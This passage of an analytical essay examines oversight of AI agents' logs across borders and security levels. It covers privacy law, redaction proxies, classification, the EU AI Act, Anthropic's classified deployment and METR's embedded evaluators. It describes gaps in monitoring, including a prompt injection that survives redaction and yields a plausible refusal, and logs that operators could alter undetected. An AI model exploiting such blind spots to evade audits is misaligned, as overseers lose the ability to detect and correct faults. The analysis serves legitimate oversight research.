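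The dispute was about the duty to inform people, so it did not settle whether the transfer rules apply when a hospital sends coded logs to a foreign overseer who cannot decode them. The hospital could argue that the overseer receives no personal data. A privacy regulator could answer that the rules bind the hospital, which still has the key, much as the duty to inform bound the SRB. I doubt a cautious hospital would rely on its argument alone when it could also sign the contractual clauses.

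Free text is a further difficulty because the Court of Justice also held that a personal opinion is necessarily linked to the person who expresses it. If a doctor types into a prompt that she distrusts a colleague's diagnosis, the log contains information about her as well as the patient, and replacing the patient's name with a code does not hide the doctor's identity.

Replacing names with codes would not help under the American rule, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Bulk U.S. sensitive personal data* (2025) covers this data even when it is anonymised, pseudonymised or encrypted. A case cited in the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) suggests why. Journalists obtained 3.6 billion location points from a data broker, drawn from advertising identifiers. From the movements alone, they could determine where tens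 of thousands of national security and military officials lived and worked, and then find their names. Pseudonymisation is also unlikely to exempt records from India's payment rule, since a record with no name still has an amount, a timestamp and a transaction reference.

### A redaction proxy at a consumer lender

Redaction removes information that the recipient does not need, which goes further than replacing names. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* describes how redaction worked for a US consumer credit product that used AI agents to check applicants' identities. The previous process, partly manual and partly rule-based, handled about 100 cases a day and typically took two to three days per case.

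Customers' data could now leave by two new routes, the document store and the model endpoint. The endpoint was harder to control because another company often runs such a service, sometimes in another country.

The team therefore put two components in front of the endpoint and kept both inside the permitted territory. An extraction step took from each document only the fields needed for the identity check. A redaction proxy then removed personal details or replaced them with tokens. The model received a short set of structured fields with no free text from the documents. The table linking tokens to identities never left the controlled environment.

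The paper's reference version of this design adds a final check before any data goes to the model. If the check fails, the software blocks the data, records the failure and sends the case to a human reviewer. If it passes, the software records the redaction under the case's number, so an auditor can look for model calls without such a record.

About four in five cases finished the same day. The rest went to human reviewers and took up to a week. Some needed a reviewer because the answer depended on something the extraction step had left out. The paper does not give the number, so redaction may have slowed up to one in five cases.

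The design is a credible way to limit what a model provider sees, but it does not solve data residency in general, because it protects only the data sent to the model. It fails if the software misses a name or if the company hosts the proxy outside the country where the data must stay. The paper's discussion of European transfers is only legal analysis, because the system served an American product. After *EDPS v SRB*, a European lender that could reverse the tokens would have reason to doubt the paper's rather confident claim that redacted inputs are no longer personal data.

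### What redaction costs an investigator

The lender's internal auditors could start from a case number and follow the whole chain of records inside the company. An overseer abroad would be in a worse position if each operator put a similar proxy between its log and the central store.

Suppose a hospital replaces patients' exact weights with ranges in the logs it exports, because an unusual weight can help to identify someone. An AI agent orders 400 mg of a drug for a child who weighs 20 kg. The limit is 15 mg per kilogram, or 300 mg, so the order is a third too high. The exported log shows the dose and a weight of 20 to 30 kg. For a child of 30 kg, the limit would be 450 mg and the order would be within it. The overseer cannot tell from the log whether the agent made a mistake, and adding similar records from other hospitals would not help.

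Tokens cause a different problem when a harm involves more than one site. If two hospitals create their tokens separately, a patient who receives a dangerous combination of drugs, one from each hospital, looks like two patients to the overseer. The hospitals could restore the link by giving each patient the same token everywhere, as the Consolidated Audit Trail does with investors. But this attaches a longer medical history to each token, which makes the patient easier to recognise and weakens the claim that the overseer holds no personal data.

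Removing free text can also remove evidence of what caused an incident. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions for the agent in a document it will read. The lender's proxy reduced exposure to such attacks, but *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* acknowledges that a malicious instruction could survive inside a permitted field. An audit that compared each decision with the lender's policy would catch an injection that produced a result contrary to the policy, but would miss one that produced a plausible refusal. To find out where the instruction came from, an investigator would want the original document, which the proxy was meant to keep in the country.

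An operator can reduce all of these losses by keeping the originals and putting a case number on every exported record, so that the overseer can ask for the full file. The overseer then has to know which file to ask for, and may need the same approval as for a full export. The operator must also still have the file. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require operators of systems such as credit scoring to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. If an operator deletes them after six months, an investigator who arrives in the seventh month may find that nobody can match the tokens in the central store to people.

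## Classification and the secrecy of combined records

Privacy law applies to a log because of the people it describes, whereas classification depends on how much disclosure would damage national security. A log can therefore be classified even if it names nobody and never leaves the country. Of the nine operators, classification matters most to the defence ministry, whose agent sorts supply requests. Suppose the ministry and the grid operator are both American.

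### Levels, need-to-know and one-way links

Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out the main American rules for classification. Information is Confidential if an official could reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must choose the lower level if there is significant doubt about which applies. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence sources or weaknesses in infrastructure.

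A person may read a classified document only if they hold a clearance and need that particular information for official work. The second condition is known as need-to-know. A logistics officer with a Top Secret clearance may read the supply plans she works on, but not a list of informants.

In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working at MITRE for the US Air Force, turned the idea of levels into a mathematical model for computers. Each user has a level *u* and each file has a level *f*. The user may read the file only if *u* ≥ *f*, and may write to it only if *f* ≥ *u*. The second condition stops someone working with Secret files from copying their contents into an unclassified one. Together the conditions let information move up the levels but not down.

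Classification rules apply to programs as well as people. An agent on a Secret network writes its log on that network, so even a record of a successful login starts out where most people cannot read it.

Some networks enforce the upward flow with a data diode, often a fibre-optic link with a transmitter only at the lower end and a receiver only at the upper end, so no signal can travel back. This protects secrets well but makes logs harder to collect, because the sender gets no confirmation that a record arrived. If entry 5,012 goes missing, the store's software can detect the gap in the numbering but cannot request another copy over the same link.

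Anything that has to move to a lower classification level passes through a checked transfer point, where software inspects the file and a person may review it. A short form with fixed fields is fairly easy to check, but a free-text prompt is much harder because a secret can appear in any sentence.

### Harmless records that become secret together

Officials may also classify a collection of records when none of them is secret, which is called classification by compilation. Under Obama's order, they can do so if the collection "reveals an additional association or relationship" that no single record reveals and that meets the usual standard for secrecy.

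Suppose the ministry's agent handles three requests in one morning: 600 cold-weather sleeping bags for a barracks, a tanker for a fuel depot by 14 March, and blood supplies at a northern port for a medical unit. Each request is unremarkable on its own, but together they suggest the size, date and place of an unannounced operation.

Compilation is an especially serious problem for a central store because people build such stores largely to find links between records, as Project Aurora did with bank transfers. Successfully linking supply requests in the same way may produce secret information.

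The records can also come from different operators. The grid operator's agent schedules routine repairs to a power line for 14 March. The ministry's log shows that a base on that line has ordered extra generator fuel for the same week. Anyone who reads both entries knows when the base will be without mains power.

The rule allows officials to classify a compilation but doesn't require them to, and they must still be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause. The order covers only information that the US government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. It would probably cover a store that held the ministry's records or that a federal agency ran, but probably not logs that a private company pooled from the hospitals and banks.

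### The defence ministry's log

Suppose the ministry's agent makes 10,000 log entries a day, of which 9,400 are unclassified, 550 are Secret and 50 are Top Secret. Two hundred people run, maintain or check the agent. All of them may read the unclassified entries, 60 may also read the Secret ones, and eight may read everything.

A single store for all these entries needs the protection that its most secret entry requires, so it has to be on a Top Secret network. Only eight of the 200 people can use the store. The other 192 may lawfully read 94% of what it contains, but they cannot use it because half a percent of the entries are Top Secret.

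Collecting the records is easy, but acting on what someone finds in them can be hard. Each network can keep its own log and send a copy upwards, so nobody loses access to a log they could already read. But suppose one of the eight notices that the agent sends refrigerated medicines to depots without refrigerators whenever a newly formed unit requests them. Most new units are secret, so the pattern is visible only in the combined store, and the engineer who could correct the fault works for the developer and has no clearance to see it.

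Under the order, anyone who summarises classified records must copy the records' markings to the summary. The finding therefore starts as Top Secret, and someone must determine how much of it can be released. Even if the operators of all three of the ministry's networks are allowed to combine their records, as premise 2 of the argument for a central store states, the people who need the results may still be unable to get them.

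The ministry could instead label every entry and use software that shows each reader only the entries they are allowed to see. All 200 people could then read the unclassified entries. But the ministry would have to trust one piece of software to keep Top Secret entries from uncleared readers, and a reader could still search all 9,400 unclassified entries at once and piece together a secret from them.

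Leaving the ministry out of a shared store only slightly weakens the ability to detect common faults. In the earlier calculation, a faulty update caused 90 extra alarms across nine operators, three standard deviations above normal. Without the ministry, there would be 80 extra alarms and the standard deviation would be √800, or about 28. The excess would then be 2.8 standard deviations, which chance alone would produce about once in eight years instead of once in 14. The other eight operators would still detect the update, but they would miss a fault that only military requests trigger, such as the one with the refrigerators, or a harm that depends on a link through the ministry.

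### Sharing before and after September 11

The best-known argument for sharing secret records comes from the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks. Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. By early 2000 the CIA knew that Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had an American visa and that his associate Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not put them on a watchlist until late August 2001. When a New York FBI agent then asked to join the search for Mihdhar, FBI headquarters refused because it had misunderstood the rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations.

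In its 2004 report, the Commission argued that need-to-know assumes somebody can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It wanted agencies to have a stronger duty to share. It proposed that agencies keep their own databases, which authorised people elsewhere could search, rather than put everything in one database.

The argument against wider access draws on the leaks that followed it. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents that she had copied from a Secret network. They included about 250,000 diplomatic cables, which the State Department had made available there partly because of the push to share information after 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* reports that WikiLeaks published more than 600,000 classified Defense Department documents.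 The State Department responded by cutting the network's access to its cables.

Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, took a large collection of its files in 2013. A decade later, Jack Teixeira, a junior airman who maintained computers, posted classified intelligence in an online chat group.

The FBI needed a few facts about two men, and Manning could copy a vast number of records that her work did not require. A system could in principle provide the first kind of access without the second. The Commission's objection still applies, though, because in early 2000 nobody could be sure which facts the FBI would want 18 months later. Letting outsiders search the records partly answers the objection, but only if each search reveals less than the whole collection would.

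### What AI developers can see on classified networks

One argument for having the developer gather the nine operators' logs is that it supplies all nine and knows the model best. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, made public an unusual amount about what a developer can see.

Anthropic was the first frontier AI developer to put its models on the U.S. government's classified networks, according to Amodei (2026) in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the arrangement. From March 2025, the Department of War used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts,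 even though it had a Top Secret facility clearance that took 18 months of vetting. A monitoring tool recorded risk scores for the prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores either, and the tool could not block anything.

Anthropic also could not change a model or shut it down after deployment. Its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare were therefore contractual promises that it had no technical way to enforce. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) gives the same account and adds that the company had no access to any other monitoring of the model in use. The court treated the lack of access as undisputed, which matters because a company's own brief would be weak evidence by itself.

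Before each new model went into use, the department and the cloud providers tested it with prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its behaviour with earlier baselines and human answers. Anthropic responded to their feedback but did not run or supervise the tests. In its account of the facts, the court did not identify who read the risk scores afterwards or what they did about high scores.

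The department wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to drop its two bans. In March 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later retreated from the claim that Anthropic had a back door. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside a designation made under one statute.

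A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader statute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. Anthropic argued that it had no remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude by training each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

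Assurance is difficult here because the developer mainly influences the next version, which it has to train without seeing how the last one performed on the classified network. Asking about performance can also create distrust. Among his reasons for distrust, Michael cited an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic had by then told the department that it did not object to that use.

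By September the Department of Defense was close to moving all its classified AI work away from Anthropic, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

OpenAI obtained different terms. It says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its models will run only in the cloud, behind safety software that it operates itself. The software includes classifiers, which are programs that flag particular kinds of use, and OpenAI can update them. Engineers with security clearances will work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". OpenAI expects to be able to verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines, which include mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons.

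On paper, this gives OpenAI far more visibility than Anthropic had. But OpenAI did not explain whether the researchers read prompts or only alerts, or what they may tell colleagues without clearances. The contract passages it published restrict how the department may use the models but do not give OpenAI a right to see logs. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the department broke the terms, but it would first have to learn of the breach.

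In 2026 the War Department also announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that one of the two network environments involved holds information up to the Secret level, and that it was unclear how the department would use the new tools. Officials also did not specify which models would run first, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). OpenAI had asked the department to offer every AI company the terms it received, but the request does not show that the other seven have them.

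### British proposals for suppliers' AI

British proposals put more weight on evidence that the supplier and the customer agency assemble before the system goes into use. In *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, Powell and Oswald (2024) propose that the two jointly write a "system card" covering the system's supply chain, performance, security and legal compliance. The completed card would serve as the assurance case. The agency's own reviewers would judge the evidence, and contract clauses would oblige suppliers to disclose the information required for the card. An agency that had no relationship with the supplier would have to collect all the evidence itself.

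The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) makes assurance a shared task for the ministry and its suppliers. Throughout a system's life, the people who own a risk must judge whether the evidence is adequate, and they need more confidence in the system the more they rely on it. For civilian robots and autonomous systems, the ministry must also identify how military conditions differ from those the maker designed for, and test for any drop in performance.

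Secrecy makes it hard for government to get outside help with assuring AI. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers. Intelligence agencies mostly assure AI themselves, while defence lacks the staff and depends more on outside firms. Because data and operations are classified, officials struggle even to explain to a firm what they need. They also work in isolation, and may not know that another part of government has already solved their problem. Karner and colleagues recommend certification schemes for assurance providers, which could help a buyer choose a firm but would not give the firm access to secret records.

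GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, built Bailo, a tool that gathers evidence centrally. It stores AI models and the cards that describe them, and each card goes through a technical and a policy review. These cards are probably easier to share than logs because they describe a model and need not reveal what anyone asked it, but for the same reason they cannot show how the model has behaved recently.

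*The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a techUK guest article, argues that a country does not control a system it cannot evaluate for itself, wherever the data are stored. This is a good reason to build testing capacity in government. The article's main example is weaker, because the California court's findings about testing before deployment contradict its claim that the US military had no independent way to evaluate Claude.

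### Cleared staff and sanitised summaries

A supporter of central aggregation could reply that secrecy is a staffing problem. If enough overseers and engineers had clearances, they could read the combined records and write summaries for everyone else.

Cleared staff would help, because an engineer inside the ministry could see the refrigerator fault and add a rule that blocks unsuitable depots. But a clearance takes time, and Anthropic's case shows that it may bring no access to logs. The engineer also could not take the records back to the office where the developer trains the next model. Training the ordinary commercial model on them would risk putting secrets into a model that hospitals and banks use. A foreign overseer's government would need a security agreement with the United States, which rival governments that want to check each other's AI cannot rely on having.

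Summaries are often more promising, and Obama's order encourages them. Officials must, where practicable, put the secret part of a mostly unclassified document in an addendum, or prepare a version at the lowest possible classification level. The ministry's staff could invent a unit, have it request refrigerated medicines on an unclassified network, and see whether the agent makes the same mistake. If it does, they can send the developer a test case that contains no secrets. This won't work if the mistake depends on a detail that staff cannot disclose, such as a unit's code name that the agent confuses with a place.

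Even a single number may need protection. The ministry could join the shared fault count by sending one weekly total of alarms. But if the total is usually 100 and rises to 300 before an operation, anyone who sees it can tell that something is about to happen. The ministry could hide how busy it is by sending the number of alarms per 1,000 requests instead. But the overseer would then not know whether the figure came from 1,000 requests or 100,000, so it could not tell how much of any change was due to chance. Waiting three months to send the total would avoid both problems, but the total would then arrive too late to help stop a fault in progress.

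Readers of a summary also have to trust whoever wrote it, and the ministry's staff may have reasons to make the agent's record look better than it is. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide errors or prevent embarrassment, and it encourages authorised holders of the information to challenge a classification they think is wrong. An outside overseer can instead ask for a declassification review, but has to describe the record well enough for officials to find it, which is difficult for someone who has seen only the summary.

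## Separate regulators, and examiners who go to the records

Even when records are not secret and can cross borders, there may be no regulator entitled to see them all. Suppose one of the three hospitals is in Germany and one of the three banks is in France. Both countries write decimals with a comma, and a faulty update makes the agent ignore it. The hospital's agent orders 25 mg of a drug instead of 2.5 mg, and the bank's agent reads a debt of €102.50 as €10,250 and recommends refusing a loan. Germany's medical-device authority investigates the dose, and France's banking supervisor investigates the loan. Each sees only one puzzling mistake, but anyone who saw both would probably guess the cause.

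### Why governments divide oversight

The simplest reason for having separate regulators is expertise. A medical inspector can tell that a dose is dangerous, and a banking supervisor can tell that a loan file lacks proof of income, but few people can do both.

Some overseers must also be independent of the government. European data protection authorities oversee ministries as well as companies, so EU law bars governments from giving them instructions. The EU AI Act relies on this independence for high-risk AI in policing, border control and the courts. The current text of Article 74, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires each member state to appoint its data protection authority, or a body that meets the same conditions, to supervise these systems.

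Dividing records also limits what the state can do with them. A tax inspector who could search hospital logs would learn things that patients told only their doctors. Laws therefore often let an agency use information only for the purpose for which it collected it. When the AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor, investigates a company, it may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, applies a similar limit between the Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

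Bodies that protect fundamental rights face a different restriction. If an equality body suspects that the bank's agent discriminates, the AI Act lets it request documents from the banking supervisor, though it may have direct powers under other laws.

The Act still expressly allows the German and French authorities to warn each other, and it lets authorities propose joint investigations of systems that present a serious risk in at least two member states. But someone first has to suspect that the dose and the loan are related.

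### Who must keep the logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging rules cover high-risk systems, which include credit scoring and many medical devices. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. In the example, these are normally the developer and the operator.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system after its release. Article 19 requires the provider to keep them for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer, with the same limit. Banks keep their logs with the other records that financial law requires.

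Under Article 21, an authority that makes a reasoned request can access the provider's logs, again only if the provider controls them. The article doesn't mention the deployer's logs. To get those, the authority has to use its general powers to inspect products on the market, which Article 74 extends to deployers.

Under Article 78, an authority may request only data that are strictly necessary for its task, must protect them, and must delete them once it no longer needs them. An authority that collected every log in case it proved useful would struggle to meet those conditions. The Act gives the authority a right to query the logs but mostly leaves custody with the companies.

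Article 74 also determines which authority may ask for records. The French bank answers to its financial supervisor. If the German hospital's agent is a high-risk medical device, the device authority is in charge. Since the 2026 amendment, Article 75 adds the AI Office, which alone supervises many systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The AI Office would therefore supervise the developer of the loan agent, while the French supervisor remained responsible for the bank that uses it. If the bank had instead bought a general-purpose agent and repurposed it for credit scoring, the bank would count as the provider, and its financial supervisor would oversee it as both provider and user. The Act does not cover systems that serve exclusively military purposes.

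Most of these logging duties have not started because Parliament and the Council postponed the rules for high-risk systems, citing the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, six days before the earlier original start date.

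The delay covers Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26 but not Articles 74 and 78, so the Act's rules on who supervises and on secrecy already apply, but the duty to keep the logs does not yet. Mahale (2026) also points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that people affected by certain AI decisions have had a right to an explanation since August 2026, 16 months before anyone has to keep the logs that could support one.

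Even then, systems already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An agent that its developer updates every few weeks would probably lose the exemption eventually, though the developer could argue that each update was too small to count.

### A trace that nobody holds in full

Suppose an applicant asks the French bank for a €20,000 loan. The bank's software logs the application and the employee who opened it. The developer's servers receive the prompt and produce the agent's answers. The agent queries a credit bureau, which matches the applicant to a file and returns a score. The bank refuses the loan because the bureau matched the applicant to the wrong person's file.

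The bank's log shows a low score, and the developer's log shows that the agent interpreted the score correctly. Only the bureau's log shows the bad match. The bureau supplies a tool and is neither the provider nor the deployer of the agent, so Articles 19 and 26 don't require it to keep that log. Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, but lets them settle the details.

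Gaps can also arise in the parts that the Act does cover. If the developer has promised to delete the bank's prompts at once, it will soon have no log of them under its control, and Article 19 does not oblige it to acquire one. The bank, the developer and the bureau could all obey the Act, and an investigator could still be unable to reconstruct the decision.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, written with the AI and compliance teams of a bank, describes a similar problem with technical documentation. A company that builds a hiring system on somebody else's model is responsible for the system's compliance, but may not get the information it needs from the model's supplier. The employer that uses the system knows even less. As a partial remedy, the Act lets an authority that cannot get information about a general-purpose model ask the AI Office, which has 30 days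 to supply whatever it considers relevant.

A supporter of a central store could say that these gaps are a reason to build one. The law could require all three companies to send their parts of the trace to one place, with a shared identifier, as the SEC required for share orders. But the SEC had authority over every firm in the chain. A European equivalent would need authority over the bank, the developer, the bureau and the provider of any other tool an agent might call.

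### Incident reports in Europe, California and New York

Incident reports are much easier to gather than logs, and the AI Act brings many of them together. A provider must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened, normally within 15 days. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. National authorities must then notify the Commission.

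Medical devices are largely outside this arrangement because device law has its own reporting system. For AI in those devices, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. If the fault with the comma killed a patient in Germany, the death would be reported through the device system. The French loan refusal might be reported under the AI Act, or not reported if nobody considered it a rights breach. A central file of AI incidents could therefore miss the death, the more serious of the two incidents.

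In the United States, California and New York have created separate duties for developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report to an office in the state's financial regulator.

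Suppose the developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that it has lost control of a model, with no immediate danger to life. It must tell New York's financial regulator by 4 March and California's emergency agency by 16 March, so California could hear 12 days later than New York. Both laws cover catastrophic risks and apply to developers, so an ordinary medication error at a hospital would not have to be reported under either. An American overseer who had every state report could still know almost nothing about how the nine operators' agents behave.

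### Derivatives and intelligence: two precedents

Financial regulators have tried to combine records held in many countries. During the 2008 crisis, they could not tell who owed what to whom in derivatives that banks traded privately. In 2009, the G20 governments agreed that banks should report these contracts to databases called trade repositories. Several countries set up their own repositories, which left the global data divided among them.

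In a 2014 feasibility study, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, compared ways to combine data held in separate repositories. Under physical centralisation, every repository would copy its data into one global database. Under logical centralisation, the data would stay in the repositories, and a central index would find and combine what a regulator requested. The Board thought that either approach could give regulators a usable global picture, but that they could not get one if each had to collect and combine the data alone.

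Both designs required common identifiers for contracts. If a London bank and a New York bank each report the same $10 million contract to their local repositories, a regulator will count $20 million unless both reports have the same identifier. Both also required changes to secrecy laws. American law at the time made foreign regulators promise to cover certain legal costs before they could see a repository's data, a condition that Congress removed in 2015. Regulators spent much of the following decade on common identifiers and data formats. Leaving the records in place spared them the copying, but they still had to negotiate over law and standards, and the nine AI operators should expect the same.

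The overseers of intelligence services were less successful at following records across borders. In November 2018, the oversight bodies of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland issued a joint statement after each had investigated how its own country's services exchanged data about suspected foreign fighters. The Dutch body, for example, could check whether a Dutch service was allowed to send a name to Norway, but not what the Norwegian service did with the name. Secrecy rules also kept the Dutch body from discussing the case with its Norwegian counterpart.

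The five bodies warned of a gap in oversight and asked for less secrecy among themselves, at least about data that their services had already shared. An AI developer that receives logs from several countries could create the same gap. The German authority might be able to establish that a hospital lawfully sent its logs to the developer, but not be able to follow what happened to them there.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

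Examiners can visit the place where records are kept when the records cannot be sent to them. The AI Act already requires this in one case. When a police or immigration authority builds its own high-risk system, the technical documentation stays on the authority's premises, and only examiners with the right security clearance may read it.

In 2026, AI companies began to admit resident examiners voluntarily. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments before, and for a 2025 review it relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive.

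*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the company, gives the terms in more detail. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

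METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which seems much broader than the categories it had announced. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster.

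METR disclosed all this and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how far the conclusions depend on hidden material. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside groups test the company's models before release. In November 2026, OpenAI also announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

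These examiners are well placed to see how a developer trains, tests and monitors its models, but not what happens at an operator. A METR researcher at the developer's office would not know whether the German hospital's pharmacists read the orders they approve. On the classified network described earlier, Anthropic could not see the government's prompts, so an examiner at Anthropic could not have seen them either. To check the nine operators in this way, somebody would have to send examiners to them too.

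### Grading an examiner's independence

Rules on auditing usually treat independence as something an auditor either has or lacks. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading it from 0 to 3 in three respects. These are principal (P), or who controls the auditor; substrate (S), or which models, tools and hosting the auditor's software shares with the audited system; and evidence (E), or who could falsify the records without detection.

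| Grade | P: who audits | S: what the two systems share | E: who could falsify the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its own operators | Same model, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator, the host or the provider |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the audited party hires and pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, by inventing a record before signing it |
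| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component, and a separate route to the data | Only someone who defeats the secure hardware that vouches for the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because one weakness alone can produce an undeserved pass. An auditor appointed by a regulator (P = 3) scores 0 overall if it uses the audited company's own model to read the agent's account of itself.

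Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent misses 100 faults, and a second agent built on the same model checks its work. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of the second agent's misses come from what the two have in common. The second agent then misses 90 of the same faults and catches nearly all of the other ten. If an internal audit team reports 60% of what the second agent finds, it reports about six of the 100 faults. With a model from a different vendor, the second agent would catch about 51 of the 100.

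These figures are calculated from assumed values, not measured. Changing the two assumptions behind the estimate of six faults gives results from two to 16. The figure for a different vendor is based on an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families gave only about as much information as two independent judges would. Those judges were scoring generated answers, and auditors might agree more or less often.

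METR's arrangement at Anthropic would score about 2 on P, because METR is a separate organisation. It cannot score 3, whoever funds METR, because no third party appointed METR or can enforce its access. E is probably 1, since Anthropic's own systems produce the records and Anthropic has not announced that an outsider could detect changes to them.

S depends on how the researchers work. A person who checks a record by hand shares no AI component with Claude, so that check would justify a 3. If the researchers rely on Claude to search thousands of logs, S could fall to 0. The overall grade is therefore probably 1, or 0 if Claude does the essential checks. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a provisional minimum of 2 in every respect for high-risk systems.

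On this analysis, replacing METR with a government inspector would not raise the grade, because the inspector would read the same alterable logs. In the model, even an auditor with top grades for P and S never discovers that an operator has rewritten such a log. The grade can also mislead, because nothing in the model implies that a step from 1 to 2 matters equally in each respect. It measures independence, not competence, so a badly designed audit could score 3.

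### Capture, cost and findings that don't compare

Critics doubt that a resident examiner can stay independent of its host. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. SE Gyges says that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

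SE Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, which address part of the criticism. The evaluator opened its assessment by reporting that its host had removed most of the best evidence, which an evaluator eager to please would be unlikely to do. But the terms don't address the point about revocation. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but a bank cannot send its examiners away. Legal power isn't complete protection either. A 2009 review of the New York Federal Reserve's supervision, led by the Columbia professor David Beim, found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks.

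Cost is a more serious problem when examining operators than when examining developers. Six examiners at each of the nine operators would make 54 people for one AI product, and those at the defence ministry would need security clearances. Short visits are cheaper, and METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring in three weeks. But a team of two that spent three weeks with each operator would need 27 weeks to visit all nine, while the pooled fault count described earlier could reveal a bad update within one week. Examiners are better suited to investigating what a count doesn't show, such as why the pharmacists approved a dangerous dose.

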